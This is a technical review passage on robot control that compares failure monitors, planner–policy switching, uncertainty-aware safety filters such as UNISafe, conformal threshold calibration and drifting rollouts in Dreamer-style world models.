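### Back on Track: brief corrections to a capable policy

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner to rescue a policy that has stopped making progress. The policy is π0.5, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Five small value networks, trained on 200 recorded attempts per task, estimate how close the policy is to finishing, with lower values meaning it is closer. When the average of the five, smoothed over three frames, rises above a threshold, a planner searches a learned world model for a short sequence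 of actions that leads to lower values. The robot carries out the first few actions, and the policy then resumes control. Averaging five networks makes the estimate less noisy, and using only one lowered the success rate by 8.3 percentage points. Disagreement among the networks is not used to decide when to switch to the planner.

Crosby and colleagues tested the system on ten simulated kitchen tasks, changing the starting position of the robot and usually those of the objects. They ran each of 3,000 trials twice from the same start, once with the monitor and once without. The success rate was 72.6% without the monitor and 81.5% with it. The planner turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures.

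These paired trials make it possible to separate detection from correction. Let p be the policy's failure rate, d the share of failures that the monitor flags and r the share of those that the planner rescues. Let f be the share of successes that it wrongly flags and b the share of those that the planner breaks. The gain in success rate is

$$\Delta=p\,d\,r-(1-p)\,f\,b$$

The monitor flagged 94% of failures and 16% of successes. From the counts, the planner turned about 48% of the flagged failures into successes and about 29% of the flagged successes into failures, raising the success rate by about 9 points. If these rates stayed the same, the system would make any policy that failed in fewer than about 9% of attempts worse. But the rates varied by task. On one task where the policy already succeeded 98% of the time, the monitor intervened in only 5 of 300 trials and did no net harm.

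Detection is already at 94%, so most of the room for improvement is in the planner. The success rate fell on only one task, by one point. In that task, the world model predicted successful grasps of a thin bottle, but the robot sometimes knocked it over. A physical robot arm opening a lunchbox showed the same pattern. Its success rate rose from 40% to 60%, and all 20 failures came after at least one alarm. The system doesn't check whether the world model is reliable before the planner uses it.

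The recorded attempts came from the same range of starting positions as the main tests, so the value networks and the world model had seen similar conditions. In a smaller test on four tasks, Crosby and colleagues increased one kind of change by 50% without retraining anything. Success rose from 44.5% to 62.5% with larger changes to the arm's starting position, and from 62.5% to 74.0% with larger shifts of the objects. This is evidence that the approach tolerates a moderate shift in starting conditions, but the test did not change the robot's physics.

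### Dropping a plan but keeping the planner

A planner that distrusts its current plan can also make a new one. Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica (2021), in *Acting upon Imagination*, studied when an agent can keep following an old plan instead of replanning at every step. They propose four triggers for a new plan:

- the latest prediction error is larger than the errors that usually follow a fresh plan;
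- the observed state falls outside the range that the model predicted;
- simulating the remaining actions from the new state leads to different future states than before;
- the same simulation predicts different rewards.

The first two methods use the observed residual, and the last two test whether the surprise matters for the rest of the plan. Together, the methods reduced computation by 20% to 80%, depending on the task, with acceptable returns. In CartPole, some plans were still more accurate after 19 steps than the average plan was after one, so a fixed replanning interval wastes computation.

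The fallback here is to replan with the same model. Replanning corrects for drift from the expected state, but if the model is wrong about friction, the new plan has the same fault as the old one.

### Which controller should take over

The systems with two controllers differ in what their signals measure and in who takes over.

| System | Default controller | Signal | Controller that takes over |
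|---|---|---|---|
| APAC (Fard and Trappenberg) | Model-free habit | The critic's latest prediction error | Inverse model |
| RSCA (Li) | Reactive policy | Disagreement among dynamics models | Planner that uses the same models |
| Meta-policy (Labiosa and Hanna) | None, chosen each time | Uncertainty of a policy ensemble, plus progress | Planner with an accurate model |
| Back on Track (Crosby and colleagues) | Large pretrained policy | Average predicted progress | Planner with a learned world model |

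Switching helps only if the new controller would do better from the current state. Disagreement among policies is a reason to plan, because it is evidence that the policy is unreliable, while disagreement among dynamics models is evidence that the planner is unreliable and so a reason to stop planning. Neither directly measures how reliable the alternative is. Daw and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the uncertainty of both systems, and an artificial agent could do the same by comparing the spread of the planner's predicted returns with the spread of a critic ensemble's value estimates. The comparison would still miss errors that all members of an ensemble share.

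The choice also depends on what has changed since training. In the rat experiments, the food lost its value after training. A planner could combine the new value with what it had already learned about where the lever leads, while the stored values were out of date. New targets and new mazes are similar cases, and they favour planning. A slippery floor, by contrast, makes the world model itself wrong. Daw and colleagues still expect the planner to have the advantage after an unforeseen change in a task, because it needs less new experience to adjust. Their argument depends on the planner continuing to learn. If an agent's networks are frozen, its planner will keep using the old physics. A model-free policy also learned on the old floor, but it may cope better if it happens to react well to small deviations.

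#### Policies trained in imagination

A fallback is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the controller it replaces. Suppose a planner and a policy each choose badly in 30% of states. If their failures are independent, the policy will choose well in 70% of the states where the planner fails. But if the policy was trained only on rollouts from the planner's model, it may fail in nearly all of those states, and switching to it would then help very little even if the agent detected the planner's failures perfectly.

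Most model-free policies in model-based agents are only partly independent of the learned model. An MBPO policy learns mainly from imagined rollouts that start from real states. A policy trained only on real transitions does not inherit the model's false predictions, but it may lack experience of the same rare states as the model. A designer can test whether a policy is independent enough to be a useful fallback by running both it and the planner from states that the planner's gate flags, then comparing their returns.

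Some fallbacks offer guarantees as well as independence from the world model. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes a system that switches from a learned policy to a controller already proven to reach a goal region and stay there, such as a stable but inefficient controller for a robot arm. Under the paper's assumptions, the combined system also reaches the region and stays there, however the learned policy behaves. Safety filters also rely on backups designed for the purpose. An ordinary model-free network has no such guarantee, and its performance in unfamiliar states is as uncertain as the planner's.

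#### False alarms and rapid switching

The harm from a false alarm depends on how well the fallback controller performs compared with the one it replaces. Labiosa and Hanna's planner is nearly always right, so an unnecessary plan mostly wastes time. In Back on Track, about three in ten false alarms turned a success into a failure. If a planner instead handed control to a weaker policy, it would also risk turning successes into failures, and every false alarm would lead to a worse action, even without a visible failure.

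Rapid switching creates a problem that neither controller has on its own. A plan depends on the agent carrying out its later actions or better ones, and a critic's estimate depends on its policy staying in control. For example, if the planner would steer a robot left around an obstacle and the policy would steer it right, either would succeed alone, but alternating between them may drive the robot straight into the obstacle.

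Designers can limit this in several ways. One is to give the gate memory, as Li does, but this makes it slow both to start and to stop planning. Li suggests, as future work, a high threshold for starting to plan and a lower one for stopping, which would ignore small fluctuations without delaying the response to a large jump. A third option is to commit to each choice for several steps, as Crosby's and Labiosa's systems do. Long commitments are risky when predictions are poor, as shown by the worse performance of long plans under noise.

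#### The untested direction

None of the experiments above tests a planner that hands control to a separately trained model-free policy when its dynamics ensemble disagrees. The closest is a navigation agent in Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, which weights model-free and model-based value estimates by their reliability. Errors in predicted rewards lower the reliability of the model-free estimate, and errors in predicted states lower that of the model-based one, so the agent relies less on a model that keeps mispredicting. In simulated searches for a hidden target, the full agent learned faster and moved more safely than standard baselines.

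This agent has no ensemble, blends the two estimates instead of switching, and relies on errors it has already observed. A direct test of disagreement would compare the switching agent with the planner alone, the policy alone, and a control that switches equally often at random times. The control is needed because switching to a good policy could raise the return even if the alarms carried no information.

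## Safety filters that take over when a robot's model is uncertain or wrong

Robotics researchers have developed safety filters that check each action a task policy proposes before the robot executes it. The filter allows the action if the robot could still avoid failure after taking it. Otherwise, a safety policy takes over. Its only aim is to avoid failure, which is a simpler job than earning reward. The filter needs only a proposed action from the task policy, so that policy can be a trained network, a planner or a person with a joystick.

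### Finding the point of no return

An alarm that goes off just before a robot fails is often too late to prevent the failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a robot pulling up a bag of Skittles. If it pulls too fast, the sweets will spill even if it then slows down or tilts the bag. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory, identifies states like this, from which no action can prevent failure.

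The designer first defines a margin ℓ(s), which is negative when the robot has failed. The safety value V(s) is the lowest margin the robot would pass through if it acted as safely as possible from state s onwards:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Here f(s, a) is the next state. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. The margin is its distance to the wall. At 12 metres the safety value is 2, because the car can stop with 2 metres to spare. At 8 metres it is −2, although the car hasn't hit the wall yet. An ordinary critic adds up rewards, so a large reward later can make up for a crash, but the minimum in this formula prevents later states from offsetting one.

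The filter uses the model to predict the state z′ that the task policy's action would lead to, and executes

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(z')>\delta\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where δ is a small safety margin and π_safe is the policy that keeps V as high as possible.

Engineers traditionally use known equations to calculate V on a grid of states, which is impractical when the robot's input is camera images. LatentSafe, the filter in the Skittles paper, instead learns V and the safety policy from imagined rollouts in a world model that compresses images into an internal state. A classifier trained on labelled recordings supplies the margin.

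Errors in the model therefore affect both the monitor and the fallback. If ice halves the car's braking, it needs 20 metres to stop. At 12 metres its true safety value is −8, but a filter trained on dry roads still calculates 2 and lets the car drive on.

### UNISafe: uncertainty as a kind of failure

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a gap in the training data can make such a filter miss a hazard. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The data had no examples of the car entering one of two hazards. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that hazard, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot elsewhere, so the filter did not flag the action as unsafe.

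Their filter, UNISafe, treats uncertain predictions as failures. It adds an ensemble of five small networks (ten for the car) that predict the next internal state from the current one and the action. The networks are separate from the world model, which is much larger and hard to train as an ensemble. Each predicts a bell curve p_k, and the uncertainty score is the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),\qquad H(p)=-\log\int p(z)^2\,dz$$

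H measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of the pooled predictions, and the second is the average spread of the individual predictions. Subtracting the second term removes most of the noise that the members agree on. For two members that predict one variable with the same standard deviation σ, the score is 0.12 when their means are one σ apart and 0.67 when they are four σ apart. The maximum for two members is log 2, or about 0.69.

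UNISafe then changes the margin to

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin turns negative when the classifier predicts a failure or when the uncertainty passes the threshold ε. Because the filter learns its safety value from this margin, it avoids uncertain transitions and also states from which the robot could no longer avoid them. MOReL does something similar when it sends unfamiliar state-action pairs to HALT, but it shapes a single policy during training. UNISafe's filter stays active on the finished robot and can guard a policy that it never trained with.

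Seo and colleagues also have the robot stop and ask for human help if the fallback safety policy's own action has an uncertainty above ε. In a demonstration, the robot carried on when they changed the colour of a block but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images. Because the check only measures whether the fallback's next step is familiar, it can't rule out that the step will fail.

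### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Designers usually can't tune the uncertainty threshold on unforeseen failures because they have no examples of them. Seo and colleagues instead set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only examples of normal operation.

Suppose a designer has nine recorded trajectories of 20 steps each, none used for training. She wants at least 90% of the steps to pass in at least 80% of normal trajectories.

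1. For each trajectory, she sets aside the two highest uncertainty scores and notes the highest one left.
2. She sorts the nine results: 0.21, 0.24, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.36, 0.41, 0.60.
3. With N trajectories and an accepted failure rate α, the threshold is the value at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is 0.41.

The method works because a tenth normal trajectory is equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of landing in the lowest eight, where its score is at most 0.41. The method doesn't assume the scores follow any particular distribution, but it does require the new trajectory to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

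The guarantee therefore limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it does not limit how many dangerous predictions the filter misses, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar cases. For the block task described below, Seo and colleagues used 100 trajectories and set both tolerances to 5%. An episode of 96 steps, the average length with UNISafe, can then include four false alarms and still be within the guarantee's limit.

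The guaranteed rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. Seo and colleagues calibrated a physical robot's filter on 30 trajectories, aiming for 90% coverage. With so few trajectories, there is about a 4% chance that the real coverage is below 80%. Once the filter starts overriding actions, the robot may also produce trajectories that the calibration set doesn't represent.

### What UNISafe prevented

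Seo and colleagues could calculate the true safety value for the simulated car, so they measured how often the filter correctly classified states as safe or doomed. When the training data contained no failures, UNISafe correctly classified 95% of the doomed states and 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the figure for doomed states to 43 or 44%. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 did much less harm, reducing the figure for safe states to 85%.

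The choice of score made less difference than the threshold. The plain variance of the members' means had a balanced accuracy (the average of the two recognition rates) of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for the divergence. A detector that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar did much worse, at about 0.78. The model tends to predict ordinary-looking states even for strange actions, as it did with the jumping car, so a detector has to take the action into account.

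UNISafe's advantage over LatentSafe depended on gaps in the data. With 1,000 expert trajectories that avoided danger and 50 random ones, LatentSafe classified 30% of the states where failure was unavoidable as safe, and UNISafe 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions, 82% of UNISafe's runs stayed safe, compared with 63% of LatentSafe's. But over roughly 10,000 ordinary starting positions, the figures were 97% for UNISafe and 98% for LatentSafe. With 500 random trajectories instead of 50, the two filters classified states equally well. In the car experiments, Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the camera's view, because that area was safe but unfamiliar.

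#### Plucking a block from a stack

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The task policy was DreamerV3, and the world model learned from 3,000 safe and unsafe trajectories. Each controller ran from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Controller | Finished safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
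| Task policy alone | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, using the variance of the members' means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe, using the largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |

UNISafe failed a third less often than LatentSafe and finished slightly more often, but it overrode five times as many actions. The version that used the variance of the means had the lowest failure rate, although a two-point difference could be chance with 1,000 runs each. It stood out more for running out of time in over a quarter of its runs. UNISafe's score and the variance of the means were almost equally accurate in the car task, so a small difference in detection on a simple task can accompany a large difference in how often a robot finishes a harder one.

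Seo and colleagues then changed the blocks' size, weight and friction. They also tried a second task policy, trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations. Each cell below gives the percentages of runs that finished safely, failed or ran out of time.

| Task policy and blocks | No filter | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, changed blocks | 48 / 52 / 0 | 51 / 49 / 0 | 64 / 22 / 14 |
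| Imitation, original blocks | 52 / 44 / 4 | 42 / 51 / 7 | 57 / 15 / 28 |
| Imitation, changed blocks | 17 / 58 / 25 | 18 / 62 / 20 | 38 / 31 / 31 |

The imitation policy failed more often with LatentSafe than with no filter. A filter that relies on a wrong model can therefore do harm by replacing acceptable actions with worse ones.

The changed blocks are a weak test of changed dynamics because they were harder for the policies but apparently no harder for the world model to predict. Without a filter, the model's average loss was lower with the changed blocks than with the original ones for both policies (44.5 against 59.3 for DreamerV3).

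Penalizing uncertainty during training did not make the filter unnecessary. Seo and colleagues trained a policy offline with LOMPO, a method related to MOPO that works with camera images, and subtracted the same divergence score from the reward. The policy failed in 63% of runs with the original blocks and 95% with the changed ones. Adding UNISafe cut these rates to 26% and 36%, while 33% and 23% of runs timed out.

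#### Jenga on a physical robot

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe and LatentSafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, which involves pulling a block from a tower and placing it on top. The training data were 480 successes, 90 collapses and 150 random movements that touched nothing. They then replayed the actions from 50 recordings in which the tower had fallen. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe, even though LatentSafe had a stricter safety margin to help it intervene. UNISafe overrode 19% of the actions and LatentSafe overrode 8%.

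This is a large effect, but a filter that froze the robot at the start would have scored 0%. All the replays were of failed attempts, so they could not measure how often UNISafe would interfere with a successful one. In a separate demonstration, a human operator could still tilt and extract blocks with the filter running.

### Correcting the safety value with observed errors

Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbance appears during operation, and they warn that the model can mispredict even a familiar transition. A filter developed in 2026 addresses both problems by measuring the observed residual e_t after each step. This is the distance between the internal state that the model predicted and the one it infers from the new camera images.

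It then keeps a running estimate q_t of how large these errors are. The method, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts q_t during operation so that in the long run only a chosen share of errors exceeds it, 20% in these experiments. Before acting, the filter searches all states within a distance q_t of the predicted one and uses the lowest safety value it finds:

$$\bar V(z)=\min_{\lVert z'-z\rVert\le q_t}V(z')$$

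Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.5, which drops by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction. The safety policy takes over if the lowest value within distance q_t falls below a threshold, which was 0.15 in the simulated arm experiments. If q_t is 0.5, the lowest value is 0.4 and the task policy continues. If recent errors have raised q_t to 2, the lowest value is 0.1 and the safety policy takes over. When the model predicts well, q_t is small and the filter rarely interferes.

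#### A slippery patch

In the clearest comparison, a simulated car enters a slippery zone and suddenly speeds up. UNISafe's uncertainty score barely changed and stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. A map of the scores showed no noticeable difference inside and outside the zone. The car's state and action still resembled the training data. The score also failed to detect changed physics in Push-T, a simulated pushing task.

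A third filter, ACoFi, adjusts its safety threshold when its critic's estimates are inconsistent from one step to the next. It also failed to respond in time, because a critic trained in an inaccurate model can give estimates that are consistent but wrong. The prediction error, however, rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the error-aware filter steered away from the obstacle.

#### A globe, a vase and a delayed camera

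In the next test, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 1,714 safe and 1,286 failed trajectories. When the model had only its natural errors, the error-aware filter had the fewest failures of the four filters and a success rate similar to the others.

The researchers then created mismatches in two ways. They doubled or halved the length of time that the world model treated as one step, or fed it camera images that were up to four steps old. Under these shifts:

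- the error-aware filter finished the task most often and failed far less than LatentSafe and ACoFi;
- UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all, but often ran out of time, because its score kept crossing the threshold and the safety policy kept pulling the arm back;
- the error-aware filter also ran out of time more often than it had without the shifts.

UNISafe rarely failed in this task, although it crashed on the slippery patch. The error-aware filter paper suggests that disagreement was common here because the arm made many contacts and had a larger range of actions. If so, UNISafe was cautious because the task was complicated, and it would have prevented some failures without detecting the shift. Comparing it with a filter that intervened equally often but at random times would help show whether UNISafe detected the shift or was just cautious throughout the task.

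#### Throwing a tomato

The researchers then tested the four filters on a physical robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each filter in three conditions, for 480 runs. In familiar conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures.

In the second condition, the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan. UNISafe and the error-aware filter still rescued many throws, while LatentSafe and ACoFi mostly could not. In the third condition, the model received images that were ten steps old, a delay of about two-thirds of a second. The error-aware filter kept working, but the next-best filter made only half as many rescues. Ensemble disagreement can detect an unfamiliar action like the jerk, but each delayed image was familiar and only out of date, so nothing in it would make the ensemble's predictions disagree.

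Because these were replays, the filters could not get the robot stuck the way UNISafe had in simulation. With the search for the lowest safety value, each step took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters, but this still fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps per second.

#### What adaptation cannot correct

The error-aware filter becomes more cautious when its model is wrong, but it does not learn the new dynamics. On the icy road, a large error would lower the safety value and make the car brake earlier. The filter would not calculate that the car now needs 20 metres to stop, and its safety policy would still brake as it was trained to on dry roads. The error also has to appear while the car still has room to stop. If the first sign of ice comes 12 metres from the wall, the car will crash whatever the filter does.

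The method's guarantee covers prediction errors, not crashes. Without a cap on q_t, adaptive conformal inference meets its long-run target even when conditions change. But a very large q_t would make every state look dangerous, so the researchers capped it at a value taken from calibration trajectories. With the cap, the guarantee again depends on new trajectories resembling the calibration ones. If they do, at least 95% of trajectories should have errors outside the radius on no more than about 30% of steps under the simulated arm's settings. For the physical arm, which had only 30 calibration trajectories, the corresponding figures are 75% of trajectories and about 45% of steps. A severe shift could push errors past the cap at every step, and the guarantee would then not apply.

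### Robots that stay safe and never finish

A safety policy moves the robot back to a comfortably safe state without regard to the task, then returns control to the task policy, which may propose the same action again. If the filter keeps rejecting that action, the robot repeats the loop until time runs out. The task policy may also be unable to resume after an interruption because it was not trained with interruptions. This is the reported reason for the error-aware filter's unfinished runs.

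How much this matters depends on how bad a failure is compared with an unfinished task. In the block experiment, UNISafe's failure rate was 10 points lower than LatentSafe's, but its rate of unfinished runs was 7 points higher. It was therefore the better choice if a failure was at least 0.7 times as bad as running out of time, which is true for nearly any robot. Taken at face value, the version using the variance of the means had a failure rate 2 points lower than standard UNISafe's and a rate of unfinished runs 20 points higher, so it would be worth using only if a failure were more than ten times as bad as an unfinished run. Toppling a vase may well be that bad, but some robots, such as the Mini Wheelbot, can't safely wait.

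A safety filter can become less restrictive as the agent learns. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter that avoids both failures and regions where a model ensemble is uncertain. The agent collects data with the filter active and retrains the ensemble, and the filter then allows actions in the larger region where the ensemble has become certain. The filter also changes actions as little as possible. For example, if actions range from −1 to 1 and the filter allows only values of 0.5 or more, the agent executes 0.5 when its policy proposes 0.2.

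On CartPole and a simulated walker, this agent had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than established safe-learning methods, and it performed as well or better. The approach suits an environment that stays the same while the agent explores it.

### Calibrating on bad states

UNISafe's threshold limits false alarms on normal data. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, instead sets a threshold to limit missed alarms on states known to be bad. The agent is a model-free controller that sets generators, batteries and voltage equipment in an electricity distribution network. The alarm is based on disagreement among an ensemble of critics, each of which predicts a full distribution of future returns.

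The fallback is a conventional optimiser that uses the network's known physical equations, so it does not make the same errors as the learned controller. However, it plans only one period ahead and is slower.

Zhang set the threshold by simulating disturbances, such as surges in demand and losses of solar power, and keeping the states in which the controller did much worse than a reference policy. With a miss tolerance of 10%, the threshold is the score that about 90% of these critical states reach or exceed.

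| Miss tolerance | Episodes using the fallback | Excess constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The constraint cost measures violations of voltage and loading limits. If the fallback removed all the excess cost wherever it was used, choosing episodes at random would remove about 76% and 62% of it. Disagreement therefore identified the harmful episodes better than chance, but the stricter setting uses the optimiser in three-quarters of episodes.

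In the same study, critic disagreement was hardly better than simple novelty measures at telling unfamiliar episodes from familiar ones. Disagreement among five critics had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.976 for a nearest-neighbour detector. Disagreement was much better at ranking unfamiliar episodes by how much reward the controller lost. Its rank correlation with the loss was 0.61, while the correlations for the novelty measures were slightly negative.

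Unlike UNISafe's threshold, Zhang's needs examples of failure, and its 90% figure applies to the calibration states themselves. A kind of disturbance that the designer did not simulate could produce harmful states that score below the threshold.

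## Dreamer-style models: rollouts that drift while disagreement falls

UNISafe and the knowledge-boundary filter of Liu and colleagues both measure disagreement in a latent state, the compressed representation that a world model learns from camera images. They rely on disagreement rising when an imagined rollout departs from reality. In Dreamer-style world models, the dominant design for learning control from images, disagreement can instead fall as the rollout drifts.

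### A prediction before the image and a correction after it

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced it for a planning agent called PlaNet. Its latent state has two parts. The first, h, is a memory that a recurrent network updates by a fixed rule. The second, z, is a random sample, so the model can represent several possible futures. At every step t, with previous action a and new image x, the model does three things:

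1. It updates the memory: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).
2. Before the image arrives, it predicts the random part from memory alone, sampling from p(z_t | h_t). This prediction is called the prior.
3. After the image arrives, it corrects the prediction, sampling from q(z_t | h_t, x_t). This correction is called the posterior.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a box. The memory stores the ball's speed, and the prior gives a range of places where it might come out. When the next image shows the ball at one of them, the posterior concentrates on that place.

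PlaNet's experiments indicated that the state needs both a random and a deterministic part. A purely random state has trouble carrying information over many steps, while a purely deterministic one can't represent several possible futures and has errors that a planner can easily exploit.

During an imagined rollout, there are no images to correct the model's predictions, so each prior sample becomes the input to the next step. DreamerV3 trains its policy and critic on such rollouts, with a horizon of 16 steps (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). The trained policy then acts without search.

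Training pulls each prior towards the posterior that follows it, so the prior is trained only on single steps, each starting from a state that a real image has just corrected. The PlaNet paper identifies this as a limitation, because a model with limited capacity that is best at predicting one step may not be best at predicting many. It proposes an extra training term for longer predictions, which helped several models, although the final PlaNet agent did not need it.

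### An ensemble beside the model

An RSSM is a single model, so measuring disagreement requires extra networks. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, added five small predictors of the kind that Liu and colleagues' filter uses. The resulting agent, Plan2Explore, used the predictors' disagreement score as a reward for exploring. If the score is too high somewhere, the agent goes there, collects data and retrains the networks, and the score falls. A gate that uses the same score to reject imagined states does not correct it this way, because rejecting a state collects no data from it.

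The RSSM produces the rollout, and the five networks in the ensemble score it one transition at a time. A low score therefore means that the step from an imagined state is familiar, but the real robot might not be in that state by then.

### Fifty imagined steps against the simulator

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether the score nevertheless tracks the error that builds up over a rollout. Their four simulated control tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move. On each task they trained Dreamer agents five times, for a million steps each, with both the original RSSM and the later version whose random part consists of discrete categories. They computed the disagreement score from five one-step predictors, using the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence that MACURA uses.

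After training, they collected 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per run, then picked the ten states with the lowest disagreement, which they call in-distribution, and the ten with the highest, which they call out-of-distribution. Many of the out-of-distribution states came from replaying a fixed series of actions inside the model until the actions no longer suited the imagined state. The physics never changed, so these states test how the model handles unfamiliar inputs but don't test how it handles changed dynamics.

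From each chosen state, Berger and colleagues ran ten rollouts in which the model worked only from its own predictions, as in Dreamer's training, and ten in which real images corrected the state before every prediction. An extra network, the decoder, translated latent states into body positions. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and took the mean absolute difference between predicted and true positions. If the decoder gives 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 for three positions and the true values are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, the discrepancy is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0)/3, or about 0.17.

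| Rollout | Start | Discrepancy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined | Low disagreement | Grows | Stays low |
| Imagined | High disagreement | Grows | Starts high, then quickly falls to the level of the first group |
| Corrected by images | Low disagreement | Stays low | – |
| Corrected by images | High disagreement | Starts high, then falls | – |

Both versions of the RSSM behaved this way. The high-disagreement starts did have larger errors, so the score was informative at the first step, but it became misleading after that. By the later steps of an imagined rollout, a gate that checked the current score would have treated the two groups alike, even though one had started from states the model handled badly.

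The decoder is imperfect, but it is unlikely to have caused the result. It decoded familiar states accurately when images corrected them, and the imagined rollouts were moving into familiar latent regions. Sampling is a larger complication. The rollouts sample from the prior at each step, so two rollouts from even a good model can separate over 50 steps. Some of the growing discrepancy may therefore be randomness that the model predicts, which disagreement is not supposed to measure.

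Fifty steps is also about three times DreamerV3's horizon, so errors in these rollouts grow larger than those an ordinary Dreamer policy learns from. But disagreement fell early, so shorter rollouts don't avoid the drop.

### The pull of familiar states

Berger and colleagues attribute the falling score to an attractor effect, in which the model's transitions draw a rollout towards latent regions that the training data cover well. For example, if a real cheetah trips and lands on its back, an RSSM might predict the stumble and then, a few steps later, a cheetah in full stride. The five predictors now receive the latent state of an ordinary run. They were trained on many such runs, so they agree about the next stride even though the real cheetah is still on its back.

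The evidence for the effect is a set of maps of the latent states, compressed into two dimensions. Berger and colleagues mapped the best training run on each task, drew arrows for the average one-step movement in each area, and overlaid one rollout from a familiar start and one from an unfamiliar start. The unfamiliar rollout bent towards the main flow of arrows. The maps for the other tasks looked similar.

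Berger and colleagues call this analysis qualitative and say its findings should count as "observations rather than definitive findings". A two-dimensional plot can make paths appear to merge when they remain apart in the full latent space, and a few selected rollouts can't show how often the effect occurs. The measurements of discrepancy and disagreement are stronger evidence, with 500 samples at each step. They establish that discrepancy can grow while disagreement falls, and the attractor is the proposed explanation.

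The way an RSSM is trained may explain this drift. Every training target is the latent state of a real image, so even a network that receives a strange input has only been trained to produce ordinary outputs. The same thing may have happened with Seo and colleagues' simulated car, which jumped to a safe spot when the model had no data on entering a hazard. Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way these models compress images, and they expect that a better uncertainty score alone won't solve the problem. They leave a formal account of the attractor to later work.

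A gate could partly compensate by taking earlier scores into account. Infoprop's running total of uncertainty, for instance, doesn't fall when the latest score does, so it would preserve the warning from a high-disagreement start. It would help less with the low-disagreement starts, where error grew although no step produced a high score. The total would still rise with each step, but it would be little more informative than a step count.

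#### How state-based ensembles differ

For comparison, Berger and colleagues mapped the rollouts of Infoprop's ensemble, which predicts a simulated cheetah's joint positions and velocities directly. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became visibly unstable, and error and disagreement rose together. This is a much better way to fail because a gate can detect the rising disagreement. The comparison is loose because the cheetahs belong to different benchmark tasks and the agents use different learning algorithms.

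State-based ensembles can also understate their errors. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) rebuilt the robot world model behind RWM-U and tested its ensemble of predictors. Even one step ahead, errors were larger than the ensemble's spread implied. But the spread ranked errors better than the number of steps predicted ahead did, so a threshold on it could still be useful if the designer sets it from measured errors instead of treating the spread as an error bar.

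Not all latent models behave like Dreamer's. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) found that disagreement kept growing over 50 steps in DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a fixed image encoder.

### Rewards that are too good

A rollout that drifts back to familiar states may also drift towards high rewards. Late in training, most of an agent's recent data come from a policy that already performs well, so the familiar states are often the successful ones. In the cheetah example, the model predicts the reward for running when the real cheetah is on its back and receives almost none.

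Berger and colleagues subtracted the simulator's reward from the model's at every step, using all the random starts, or 5,000 samples per step. The predicted rewards were accurate when images corrected the model's state, but systematically too high when the model predicted without images. The policy trains on these inflated rewards, so it could learn to prefer behaviour that fails in the simulator but succeeds in the model's predictions.

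The attractor is one explanation for the excess. The policy may also have learned to find errors that raise the predicted reward, since it trained inside this model and chose its own actions during the test. Replaying actions from a policy that never trained in the model would help separate the two explanations. Berger and colleagues say only that familiar regions "appear to coincide" with good behaviour.

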